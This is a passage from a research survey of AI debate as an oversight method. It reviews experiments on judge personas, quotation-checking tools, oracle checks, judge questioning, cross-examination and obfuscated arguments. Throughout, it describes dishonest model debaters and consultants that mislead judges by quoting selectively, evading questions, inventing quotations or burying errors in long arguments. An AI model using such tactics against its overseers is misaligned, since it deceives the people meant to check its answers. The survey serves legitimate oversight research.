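All the personas opposed the model's earlier answer, so Carro and colleagues could not compare them with a judge who shared that answer or one whose description was irrelevant to the question. If an irrelevant description, such as one of a judge who collects stamps, also changed the models' choices, the effect would have less to do with pleasing the judge.

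The persona was also fictitious. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was instructed to be analytical and objective, but the debaters' opening prompts still described the persona. This protects the measurement of the debaters' choices, because the judge could not reward or punish them, but it also means that the verdicts cannot show whether pleasing a judge helps a debater win.

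### Why the less persuasive arguments looked better

In the simultaneous debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. Carro and colleagues used the verdicts to give each model two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defended its earlier answer and one for debates in which it opposed that answer. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their earlier answers, and the difference was especially large for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

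In sequential debates, the gap for Gemini was relatively small, so its size depends partly on the protocol. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their earlier answers, and it finished well behind overall only because it did much worse on the other side. Consultants also won more often with positions that matched their earlier answers, whether they chose the position or were assigned it. The persona steered models towards the opposite side, so it probably led them to positions on which they were less likely to convince the real judge.

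Carro and colleagues take the Elo gap as support for the founding claim of AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On this reading, a model argues less convincingly for something it does not believe. But the judge may have had the same leanings as the debaters. Most models would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly picked the same side of a question whichever models were arguing. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of bias with 27,756 persuasive arguments. Model judges scored a bare assertion that agreed with their training higher than a well-crafted argument against it, even when told to assess only the rhetoric. If Haiku did the same, the Elo gap could have arisen even if the debaters argued just as well for positions they did not believe.

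The quality ratings make this more likely. GPT-5-chat, which did not know which arguments matched a model's earlier answer, preferred those *against* it for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (*p* < 0.0001 for each). The models seem to have argued at least as well for the side they had not favoured, even though they lost when arguing for it.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Haiku had to decide which stance was right, while GPT-5-chat compared two texts on one named quality. Someone can find a defence of bribery clear and still reject it. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more mental effort and so leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this explanation, drawn from human psychology, applies to language models. An unpopular position may simply need more explaining. GPT-5-chat also rated arguments against a model's earlier answer as slightly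 more combative, picking them as the less combative of the two in 46% of comparisons.

Assigning a model a side it did not favour appears to change how it argues as well as what it argues for. We don't know whether describing the judge has a similar effect, because Carro and colleagues never varied the judge's persona while holding the side fixed. A simple experiment could assign the sides, describe the judge as vindictive in half of the debates, and count how often each debater appeals to punishment. An overseer who wants debaters to answer a particular judge's doubts would need this result. If the overseer only wants to hear both sides, they can assign them or keep the judge's views out of the prompt.

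### Personal details and invented statistics

When the judge is a real person, the description given to the debater can include facts about them. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people engage with arguments meant to change their opinions. Some came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was instructed to adapt its arguments to the participant's demographic details and personality, support them with fabricated statistics, or do both. Each participant was both the opponent and the person to be persuaded, and there was no separate judge.

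The combined strategy had a 51% chance of moving participants from their initial position in an interactive debate, compared with 32% for a fixed argument written by a human. Fixed arguments by GPT-4o-mini and by humans were about equally persuasive, so the 19-point difference mixes the effect of the strategy with the effect of being able to reply. Both percentages are also uncertain because there were only 33 participants.

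The study is relevant here mainly for what its instructions asked for. The researchers measured changes of opinion, which are a poor measure of how closely the model followed those instructions. Prompts that request more evidence and prompts that request invented evidence may both produce arguments full of numbers, and a coder who counts statistics would score them alike. An experimenter who uses evidence as a target therefore has to check where it came from.

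### Which features follow the prompt

Prompts most reliably control which position a debater argues. A model will usually defend the side it is assigned, particularly if the prompt forbids concessions. When a model chooses its own side, a description of the judge can change its choice. Naming a value in the prompt also makes models invoke that value more often, but the increase is almost three times as large for some models as for others, and many messages still don't mention it.

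Prompts have less control over how a model responds to its opponent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran their discussions in sequence, with essentially the same goals in the prompt, so that the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%. When neither could see the other's verdict, they agreed in 66%. GPT-4.1 had almost never given way in simultaneous discussion, but it became the most compliant model in sequence, even though the prompt still told it not to change to an incorrect verdict for the sake of agreement. No change to the goals in the prompt altered agreement nearly as much.

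Good arguments are even harder to get through instructions. Many debate prompts, including those of Carro and colleagues, ask debaters to reason logically and criticize flaws in the opponent's argument, but a debater can try to comply and still miss the flaw that matters. Training that rewards winning can also teach a model to ignore its instructions.

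## Giving debaters evidence and checking their quotations

An instruction changes what a debater tries to argue, but the claims it can support depend on its sources. If Bob's prompt requires him to back up every point but includes no document, he has to rely on memory or make something up. If he has the story of Captain Orlu, he can search it for lines that support his side, and Alice can search it for lines that contradict him. The story also limits them both, because whatever their instructions, they can't genuinely quote a line it doesn't contain.

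Debates on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, give some idea of the difference a source makes. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters without a source knew too little about these questions to build a persuasive case. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran GPQA debates both without a source and with an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which only the debaters could read. With the explanation, the debater assigned the wrong answer had to build its case from a text supporting the right one. But the prompts for that version also added rules about quoting, so the source was not the only change. The researchers also scored verdicts and did not count what the debaters cited.

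### How the quotation tool works

In debates over a hidden text, the judge can't look anything up, so a debater could invent a passage without being caught. Khan and colleagues used a simple program to prevent this:

1. The debater reads the whole story, plans its argument in a private scratchpad and chooses its quotations. It puts each one between special tags.
2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly that run of words.
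3. If it finds them, it labels the quotation as verified, and if not, as unverified. It ignores quotations without tags.
4. The labelled argument goes into the transcript, which both debaters see before their next turn.
5. The judge reads the transcript, with instructions to trust only verified quotations.

The debaters' prompt explains in advance how the tool checks quotations, so the tool can influence what they write as well as what the judge believes. In their prompt, Kenton and colleagues also warn debaters that unverified quotations will count against them. But the tool labels false quotations without removing them, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway.

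Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo made up more of theirs. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and had no overlap with the story. All these debaters had the quotation-checking tool, so the counts don't show how many fake quotations it prevented.

When Kenton and colleagues instructed debaters to give a "quote", the models often copied a character's speech, and they found nothing to copy in articles without characters. The researchers changed the word to "passage" to get supporting text of any kind.

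Exact matching can also reject an honest quotation. In one of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater arguing that they are the same quoted the article as saying that the common bile duct is formed by the union of the cystic duct and another duct. The debater had replaced some words about the duct's abbreviation and location with an ellipsis, so the program labelled the quotation unverified, although the omission did not change the meaning. The debater's mistake was to conclude that a duct must be the same as the larger duct it helps to form, which the program could not check. The opponent quoted the same passage to argue that the two ducts are different.

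### Genuine quotations that mislead

Bob can mislead the judge about Captain Orlu without inventing a word. Suppose he submits two quotations:

- "My hold stays shut until you double the fee."
- "She unfolded the invoice and went down it line by line."

Both quotations appear in the story, in that order, and the program verifies them. Bob argues that Orlu must be holding out for money because she names her price early and is still going over the bill in the last scene.

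However, Orlu hears a repeated cough between those two lines, which tells her she is listening to a recording. In the sentence after Bob's second quotation, she counts 206 colonists whose deaths she will have to report. Bob's case depends on the word "still", which is his own and has not been checked by any program. Verification shows that the quoted words are in the story, but Bob chooses which words the judge sees and what he claims they mean.

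In a debate, Alice can answer a selective quotation by quoting the next sentence, but in consultancy there is no opponent to do so. Khan and colleagues found that consultants arguing for wrong answers often quoted selectively. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and none appeared, the judge could not easily tell an honest consultant with nothing to hide from a dishonest one. This problem also arises outside experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

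A dishonest debater still seems less able to mislead a judge with selective quotations than with free prose. Khan and colleagues compared debates with only arguments, only quotations, or both, using GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotations.

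But some true answers are hard to support with quotations. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues judged the correct answer difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. A rule that rewards quotation therefore favours whichever answer the story's author stated most plainly. If the story's author never states outright that the colonists are dead, Alice has to ask the judge to infer this from a cough, while Bob can quote a captain demanding money.

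### Debate with and without a hidden source

By 2024, most of the evidence for debate between language models came from experiments in which debaters argued about a story hidden from the judge, so it was unclear how much of the benefit came from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three, only the debaters could read the source text: the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, or the expert explanations for GPQA questions. Five had no source text and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA without the explanations. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strength judged.

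Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in both groups of text tasks. The comparison with a judge answering alone, without the article, was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
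| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image task, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. When there was an article, all four judges did best by reading it themselves. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo was right 75.6% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time when it had the story.

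A verdict can be wrong even when the debate contains the right argument. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, none of which used an article. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case. A debate like that gives an overseer who wants bad reasoning exposed the right content, but it would be scored as a failure on judge accuracy. In 6 of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading.

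In Kenton and colleagues' version of open debate, only one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers, and the other has to oppose it. They reused existing debate transcripts instead of running new debates. To do this, they asked the debater model each question directly, with the article if there was one. The protagonist was whichever debater had defended the answer the model gave. They built open consultancy in the same way, by keeping only the consultancies where the consultant had defended the model's answer.

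The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with an article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of image questions. In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed with the protagonist less often, which made them slightly less accurate when it was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. On the article tasks, judges were still more accurate overall with open consultancy, probably because the model was so rarely wrong.

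For training, Kenton and colleagues care most about the cases where the stronger model is wrong, since a judge who approves those answers would reinforce the errors. But the results do not show how freedom to choose a side affects the arguments, because the transcripts came from debates in which the sides were assigned.

More recent work also lets the critic choose its side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this format on programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge could see the problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal. Compared with consultancy, debate raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and had no effect in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.)

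In the successful pairings, critics gave judges something they could test, such as an input that would make the program fail. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and judges checked solutions far less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge has to verify the critic's claims. They also suggest that some of debate's earlier success with hidden passages came from retrieving facts for the judge rather than helping it reason.

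### When a few checks make the judge worse

If judges do better when they verify claims, giving them a way to look things up should help. In 2026, a researcher tested this using descriptions, each about a page long, of the politics and history of three invented continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the descriptions and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering each question required combining several facts. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

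Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the full description and debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. The judge was either another copy of that model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. It read the finished debate but not the description. It could then ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle could answer yes, no or not addressed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

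| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge's mistakes rose from 6 to about 30, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's mistakes rose from about 59 to 83, but this increase is less certain because the 318 debates covered only 106 questions. There were no mistakes with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates. At the 1.9% rate without checks, we would expect fewer than one mistake in 39 debates, so the result does not show that 20 checks are better than none.

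The researcher read the debates that judges had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the oracle rejected a true, or nearly true, statement by the honest debater. In one case, the honest debater had unnecessarily added that a government paid a penalty "without dispute", and the judge asked whether the text stated this. The text said that the government had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility.

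The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its new errors, it checked something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, got a yes, and concluded that this debater had the better case. If Bob makes ten claims, nine of them true, and his whole case rests on the false one, a judge who checks one claim at random will get a yes nine times out of ten. A judge who checks five different claims will still miss the false one half the time. The yes is accurate, but it is almost no evidence that Bob's answer is right, and a judge who takes it as a sign of his general honesty is worse off than one who checked nothing.

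A more reliable oracle would remove many of the larger judge's errors, but that judge was already right 98% of the time. It did this well without knowing anything about the invented worlds, so the correct answers may have sounded more plausible than the wrong ones. Showing a judge only the question and the two answers would test this.

None of these checks changed what the debaters argued, because the judge made them after the debate. To influence the arguments, an overseer would have to announce the checks beforehand or run them between rounds, as with the quotation tool.

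### Choosing the rules for evidence

Both debaters should normally have the same source. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses this arrangement and hides the text only from the judge. If only Bob had the last scene of Orlu's story, Alice could not reveal the sentence he left out. The judge should probably read the source too when it can, since judges did much better with the article in front of them. Hiding the source from the judge makes sense in an experiment, or when the material is too long or too technical for the judge.

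Allowing more quotations may not make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues limited each turn to 150 words and told debaters that a short paragraph and one passage take about 100, which left room for only one or two passages. Cutting debates from three rounds to one reduced the room for evidence further but had no significant effect on judges' accuracy. A higher word limit would let Alice add context but also let Bob add more suggestive lines.

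The program may be more useful if it prints the sentences before and after each quotation. In Bob's case, the judge would see that Orlu was counting the dead, but would not learn of the recording on the radio. A coder could also measure selective quotation by counting how many of a debater's quotations still support its claim when read with the surrounding sentences.

Automatic matching takes little compute, and a debater's arguments can't make a program accept a false quotation. It works only when the evidence consists of exact words, though a program can similarly test code by running it. For mathematics, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* relies on a rule in the judge's prompt. Alice may use standard undergraduate facts, but if she cites an advanced result without a full proof, the judge must mark her solution incorrect. The rule guards against invented theorems, but it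 also excludes real advanced theorems that she cites without a full proof. It also depends on the knowledge of the judge, the weakest participant, who decides what counts as advanced.

Someone also has to decide which claims to check. With the quotation tool, the debaters decide by choosing what to quote, because the program checks every quotation they tag. In the experiment with invented worlds, the judge decided, and often chose badly. An overseer could instead let each debater choose which of the opponent's claims to check. Alice knows the story and has good reason to challenge the claim that Bob's case depends on. But Bob could use his checks on trivial errors in her argument, so the judge would still have to decide whether a failed check matters to the answer.

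## Questioning the debaters

A judge who can't look up a claim can ask the debaters about it. If the judge asks during the debate, the debaters can respond, so the question may change what they argue as well as who wins. But the judge has to choose the question without knowing the right answer, and often without knowing what evidence exists.

### What a question can do

Bob has quoted Captain Orlu's demand for double the fee. The judge hasn't read the story but knows that haggling takes two parties, so she asks Bob what the colony replied. Bob writes that Orlu had made her terms plain and that the next move was the colony's. He seems to answer the question, but he doesn't say whether the colony replied.

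The judge then asks Bob to quote the colony's first words after the demand, or to say that there are none. Suppose the reply in the story is "All well here, landing lights are on, come down." If Bob quotes it, the judge will see that the voice ignored the fee. If he says that nobody replied, Alice can quote the line and prove him wrong. He could change the subject again, but the request is now so specific that the judge would probably notice.

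The judge first asked for missing evidence, then asked a follow-up that also made Bob commit to a claim Alice could check. A judge can also force a choice between two readings, for example by asking whether Orlu would have landed if the colony had paid. Bob would rather leave this vague, because if he says yes, Alice can look for a scene that contradicts him. The judge can also make Bob answer Alice, for example by asking why the voice on the radio coughs at the same point twice. Otherwise, Bob can ignore Alice's best argument until the debate ends.

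Debaters can also infer what the judge is thinking from the judge's questions. If the judge keeps asking about Orlu's greed, both debaters may start writing for someone who believes she is greedy. The experiments with judge personas suggest that models can use this kind of information to choose what to argue.

### Debates between people

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran written debates in which the judge commented between turns and decided when to stop. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn, the judge could write up to 750 characters and had to give a probability for each answer. The debaters could see these probabilities.

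The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability for the correct answer and *t* was the number of times the judge had chosen to continue. The penalty was small, so a judge who was 90% sure of the correct answer would gain by continuing if another round justified an increase to 94%. Because the debaters didn't know which round would be the last, they always had to expect a reply to what they wrote.

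Across 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate (*p* = 0.04). Yet consultancies gave judges more chances to ask questions and showed them more evidence, averaging 4.0 rounds and revealing 5.8% of the story, compared with 2.7 rounds and 3.5% for debates. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

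Judges could comment in all of these conditions, so the ten-point gap reflects the value of an opponent and doesn't show what the questions added. The closest comparison is with the pilot debates, some of which had no comments from the judge. The debaters took turns until both agreed to end. They sometimes argued a point again because they weren't always sure they had refuted it, and judges stayed confused about basic points. Honest debaters also stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. These observations are useful, but the researchers don't quantify them, and the pilots also differed in who decided when to stop.

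### What the judges' questions brought out

The transcripts show more about how questions affect arguments than the accuracy figures do. In one story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the debaters had to say why. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

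In the human debate, the honest debater opened with the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a Russian had framed them. The judge put 70% on the wrong answer. After another round, the judge asked the honest debater to explain how the framing worked and asked the opponent for the full text of the sale. The honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The opponent's longer quotation showed that Pashkov had pocketed that invoice during the sale. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 60% to 99%.

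A human consultant defended the wrong answer to the same question. The judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use, and the consultant mentioned the arrest but said it would be hard to build a case on it. The judge then asked for a summary, the first 500 characters of the story, the last 500 and proof of Pashkov's intentions. The consultant replied cooperatively each time but never mentioned the invoice in the stolen car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but suspected that some evidence was still hidden.

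Another judge had more success with a story about "changelings", people with bodies altered for life on other planets. The consultant argued that the main benefit of becoming one was superhuman powers. The judge noticed that a quotation about the advantages of changeling bodies broke off early, and asked for the rest. The consultant instead quoted the words that came before it and claimed the whole paragraph was about powers. The judge kept asking, and the consultant eventually quoted a law that let convicts serve one year as a changeling instead of five in rehabilitation. This supported the other answer, that changelings provided labour and got shorter sentences, and the judge chose correctly.

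The consultant had already avoided quoting that passage, so it probably would not have appeared without the repeated requests. But Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts as interesting examples, and they say that the judge's success here was unusual for a consultancy. The examples show that a question can change the content of a debate, but they don't show how often this happens.

The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong and developed tactics for questioning. They advised judges to ask for more text around a quotation by giving line numbers, or to ask for parts of the story that the consultant hadn't covered. Asking for evidence supporting the other answer often failed because a consultant could say there was none, so it was better to ask for evidence that disproved that answer. Judges could also present their own best case for the other answer, since a consultant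 who tried to refute it might say something false and get caught.

Consultants also learned from the same sessions. The advice for dishonest consultants was to deny that contrary evidence existed or pretend to help, especially once the judge became suspicious. A question that works on an inexperienced debater may therefore stop working once the debater has seen it a few times. Judges in turn learned not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions.

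### Questioning GPT-4

Michael and colleagues also had people judge debates by GPT-4. In its prompt, they gave it two example debates and told it to notice how directly the debaters engaged with the judge's comments. Judges still found it hard to get new quotations from it. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

When two copies of GPT-4 debated Pashkov's motives, the judge asked one of them to quote examples of his tactics, and it repeated a line that both sides had already used. The judge then asked both debaters to summarise the story with quotations about the plot. Both quoted the line about the invoice in the stolen car, although it damaged one side's case. This second request changed the evidence in the debate but hardly affected the verdict. The judge gave the correct answer a probability of 60% before reading any arguments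 and 65% at the end, and complained that the debate had become circular.

When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended a wrong answer and 74% of those where it defended the correct one. Participants noticed that GPT-4 often revealed that its answer was wrong when they asked about the other answer or requested a summary of the whole story. Michael and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had made it bad at lying. If so, the judges' questions worked partly because the model tended to help whoever asked, and they might work less well on a model trained to win.

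Many judges also asked too few questions. In 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had ended the debate after one round, and in 8% the judge had ended it immediately after switching sides. Neither debater then had a chance to correct the judge's reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

### Debates with and without questions

In 2024, Khan and colleagues compared only the verdicts of debates with and without questions from the judge. All debates lasted three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could write a message after a round, which allowed two messages before the final arguments. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript. The 21 human judges worked on the same set of 47 questions.

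Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. The researchers found this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. For the test with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in debates on 400 items, and several models then judged the transcripts. None of these judges did better than with static debates, and the researchers describe the overall effect as a decrease in performance.

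Several things could explain why the questions did not help people. Judges were already right in 88% of debates, while people who had read the stories scored 89% on the hard questions in the dataset, so there may have been little room to improve. Two messages may also be too few for a question, an evasion and a useful follow-up. The debaters may already have covered what the judges wanted to know, since each argument was the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Or the questions may have drawn out better evidence from both sides, which would not change who won.

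The researchers' error analysis doesn't settle this. They found that in 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the correct debater had failed to address a question from the judge. But this figure combines both versions, and the judge couldn't ask questions in static debates.

Their consultancy results are even weaker evidence about questioning, because the static version also contained questions. GPT-4-Turbo asked them, and a human then read the transcript. Comparing the static and interactive versions therefore shows the effect of who asks the questions. Debate beat consultancy in both versions (*p* = 0.001 for static and 0.048 for interactive). With model judges, consultancy became more accurate as the number of rounds rose to six. Khan and colleagues think repeated questioning made the judge less deferential, but the extra rounds also gave it more evidence.

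Questions can also reveal the judge's opinion to later readers of the transcript. When the researchers trained a model judge on the human debates from 2023, they removed the human judge's last message, which often revealed the answer that judge favoured. Model judges also had better-calibrated confidence on interactive debates than on static ones, probably because they could read the human judge's messages. To test whether questions improved the arguments, experimenters should therefore hide those messages from the final judge.

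### A judge that kept asking

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model judge the same choice between asking and stopping. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. In each round, the debaters argued and selected snippets from the story. The judge then either gave them feedback and continued or ended the debate with a vote. In both cases it also gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters were shown as their reward. Debates lasted up to five rounds, each contribution was limited to 500 characters, and every prompt included one worked example.

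The experiment tested the effect of adding noise, an idea from game theory. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single move every time. In the game-theory setting, a player has *N* possible moves and can use an oracle that returns the best response to everything its opponent has done so far. If the oracle is exact, no fast algorithm can in general keep regret below the order of √*N*. That is too high to be useful for debate, where *N* is the huge number of possible messages. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret over *T* rounds can be as low as the order of √(*T* ln *N*), which is far smaller.

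To imitate this in debate, the researchers added random noise to the probabilities each debater saw, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer significantly more often than in the control debates (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). The noise distorted the debaters' picture of how persuaded the judge was, so it may have changed their arguments. However, the researchers measured only the judge's choices and probabilities. All the conditions included feedback, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

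The judge nearly always continued until the fifth round, when its prompt told it to decide. In the control debates, it often gave both answers a probability close to 50%, so it could comment four times without becoming much more certain. A model judge that can ask questions may not ask the ones that would resolve the debate, or stop when it has heard enough.

### How to isolate the effect of a question

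None of these three experiments isolates the effect of a judge's question on what debaters argue. Researchers could estimate part of that effect from Khan and colleagues' transcripts, because the static and interactive debates used the same debate questions and the same debating models. They could mark the decisive passage for each debate question in advance, then count how often it appears in each type of debate.

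Checking interactive debates for new evidence after each question would be less reliable. Judges tend to ask when they think something is missing, and debaters add evidence in later rounds anyway. The honest debater in the Pashkov debate might have quoted the planted invoice in the third round even if the judge had written nothing.

A better experiment would save each debate after the first round and continue it from there in several ways. In one continuation, the judge asks a specific question, and in another, the judge writes a message of the same length that only tells the debaters to carry on. The word limits stay the same and the judge's probabilities are hidden, so that the debaters learn about the judge's doubts only from the question. The experimenter then compares how often the requested evidence appears in the next round.

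In a third continuation, the judge could ask about something else. In the Captain Orlu example, one question might concern the colony's reply and the other the invoice. If the debaters quote each piece of evidence more often after the question about it, the judge is controlling which evidence they use. If both questions lead them to quote both pieces more often, and by the same amount, they may be quoting more just because the judge challenged them.

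Coders would also have to separate answers from evasions. Michael and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how well each debater responded to the judge's concerns, but a judge who hasn't read the story could give a polite evasion a high rating. A coder with access to the story could check whether the reply contains the requested fact. If it doesn't, the experimenter could continue the debate both with and without a follow-up question to see whether asking again helps.

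### Cross-examination

Judges can't always stop a debater from evading. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran human debates at OpenAI in late 2019, which they describe in *Writeup* (2020). They used short but confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The debates still didn't work reliably with better judges who could interact with the debaters, even when those judges spent about an hour on each debate.

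In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question in return. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered, so debaters could get away with not answering.

The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim. This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still exploit ambiguity. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and debaters whose claims were attacked could say they had meant something else.

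In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was just after making a particular claim. Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. The copies can't communicate with one another or see what happened later in the debate. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

Suppose Bob writes that Orlu left "because of the payment". Alice asks a copy of Bob, taken at that moment, whether anyone in the colony negotiated with Orlu. The copy doesn't know that Alice is about to bring up the recorded voice, and it answers yes. After she brings it up, Bob claims he only meant that Orlu wanted more money, whether or not anyone was there to pay it. Alice can quote the copy's answer to show that he has changed his position. To avoid such contradictions, Bob would have to decide on every detail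 of his story before he knew which details Alice would attack.

With people, the researchers had to approximate the copies, for example by using teams of two. Language models make this simpler because an experimenter can give a new copy only the transcript up to the chosen point. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. A debater can ask separate copies about different parts of a proof that nobody could read in full, and check whether their answers are consistent.

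Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice, but they don't report how often it exposed a contradiction. The rule that lets debaters pick the best of an opponent's several answers to show the judge may hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A dishonest opponent could show the judge only the bad answer. Showing all ten would reveal that it was an exception, although the judge would have more to read.

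### When nobody can find the mistake

Cross-examination works on a debater who is vague or inconsistent. Barnes and colleagues found a harder problem in arguments too big for either debater to understand fully. Under their rules, the judge had to treat an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very long argument containing a small mistake, because the honest debater might know the mistake existed but be unable to locate it. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

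Suppose Bob gives an argument with 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, but nobody knows which. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%. To have a 50% chance, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

If Alice could tell which half of Bob's argument contained the mistake, she could keep halving it, as in the debate about counting primes, and reach a single step in ten rounds. This fails if she knows only that the conclusion is false, perhaps because she solved the problem another way, and both halves look equally sound to her.

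By questioning the debaters, the judge can expose one who is hiding something, because he will eventually evade a question or contradict himself. The consultant in the changeling story knew which passage to avoid, and the judge could ask for that passage by its position in the text. But Bob may not know where his mistake is. In that case he can answer every question about step 412 directly and consistently, as can every copy of him, and his answers look just like those of an honest debater with a correct argument.

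Questions can still help if they test the argument as a whole. Alice could ask Bob to apply the same reasoning to a simpler problem with a known answer, such as an ordinary ice cube melting in a glass. If his reasoning implies that the water level will rise, the judge can reject it without finding the faulty step. But Alice has to think of a case where the mistake changes the answer, and there may not be one simple enough for the judge.

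The judge could also ask how certain each step is. If every step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who does this calculation won't be confident in Bob's conclusion. But a correct argument with 1,000 equally certain steps would get the same 37%, so the judge would also distrust honest debaters whenever the truth takes many steps to explain.

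Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in their own debates. But the debaters could also quote from a story, and a few lines were often enough to settle the answer, so we can't credit the judges' questions for this. For harder domains, they suggest letting judges report low confidence when a debate hasn't helped them. In the worst case, a judge could accept an answer only when its debater had proved it. This would protect the judge from Bob's long argument, but Alice could no longer win with a sound argument that Bob couldn't refute.

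A judge who can only ask questions depends on at least one debater being able to say where an argument goes wrong. Researchers later designed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments during training.

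## Selecting and training debaters to win

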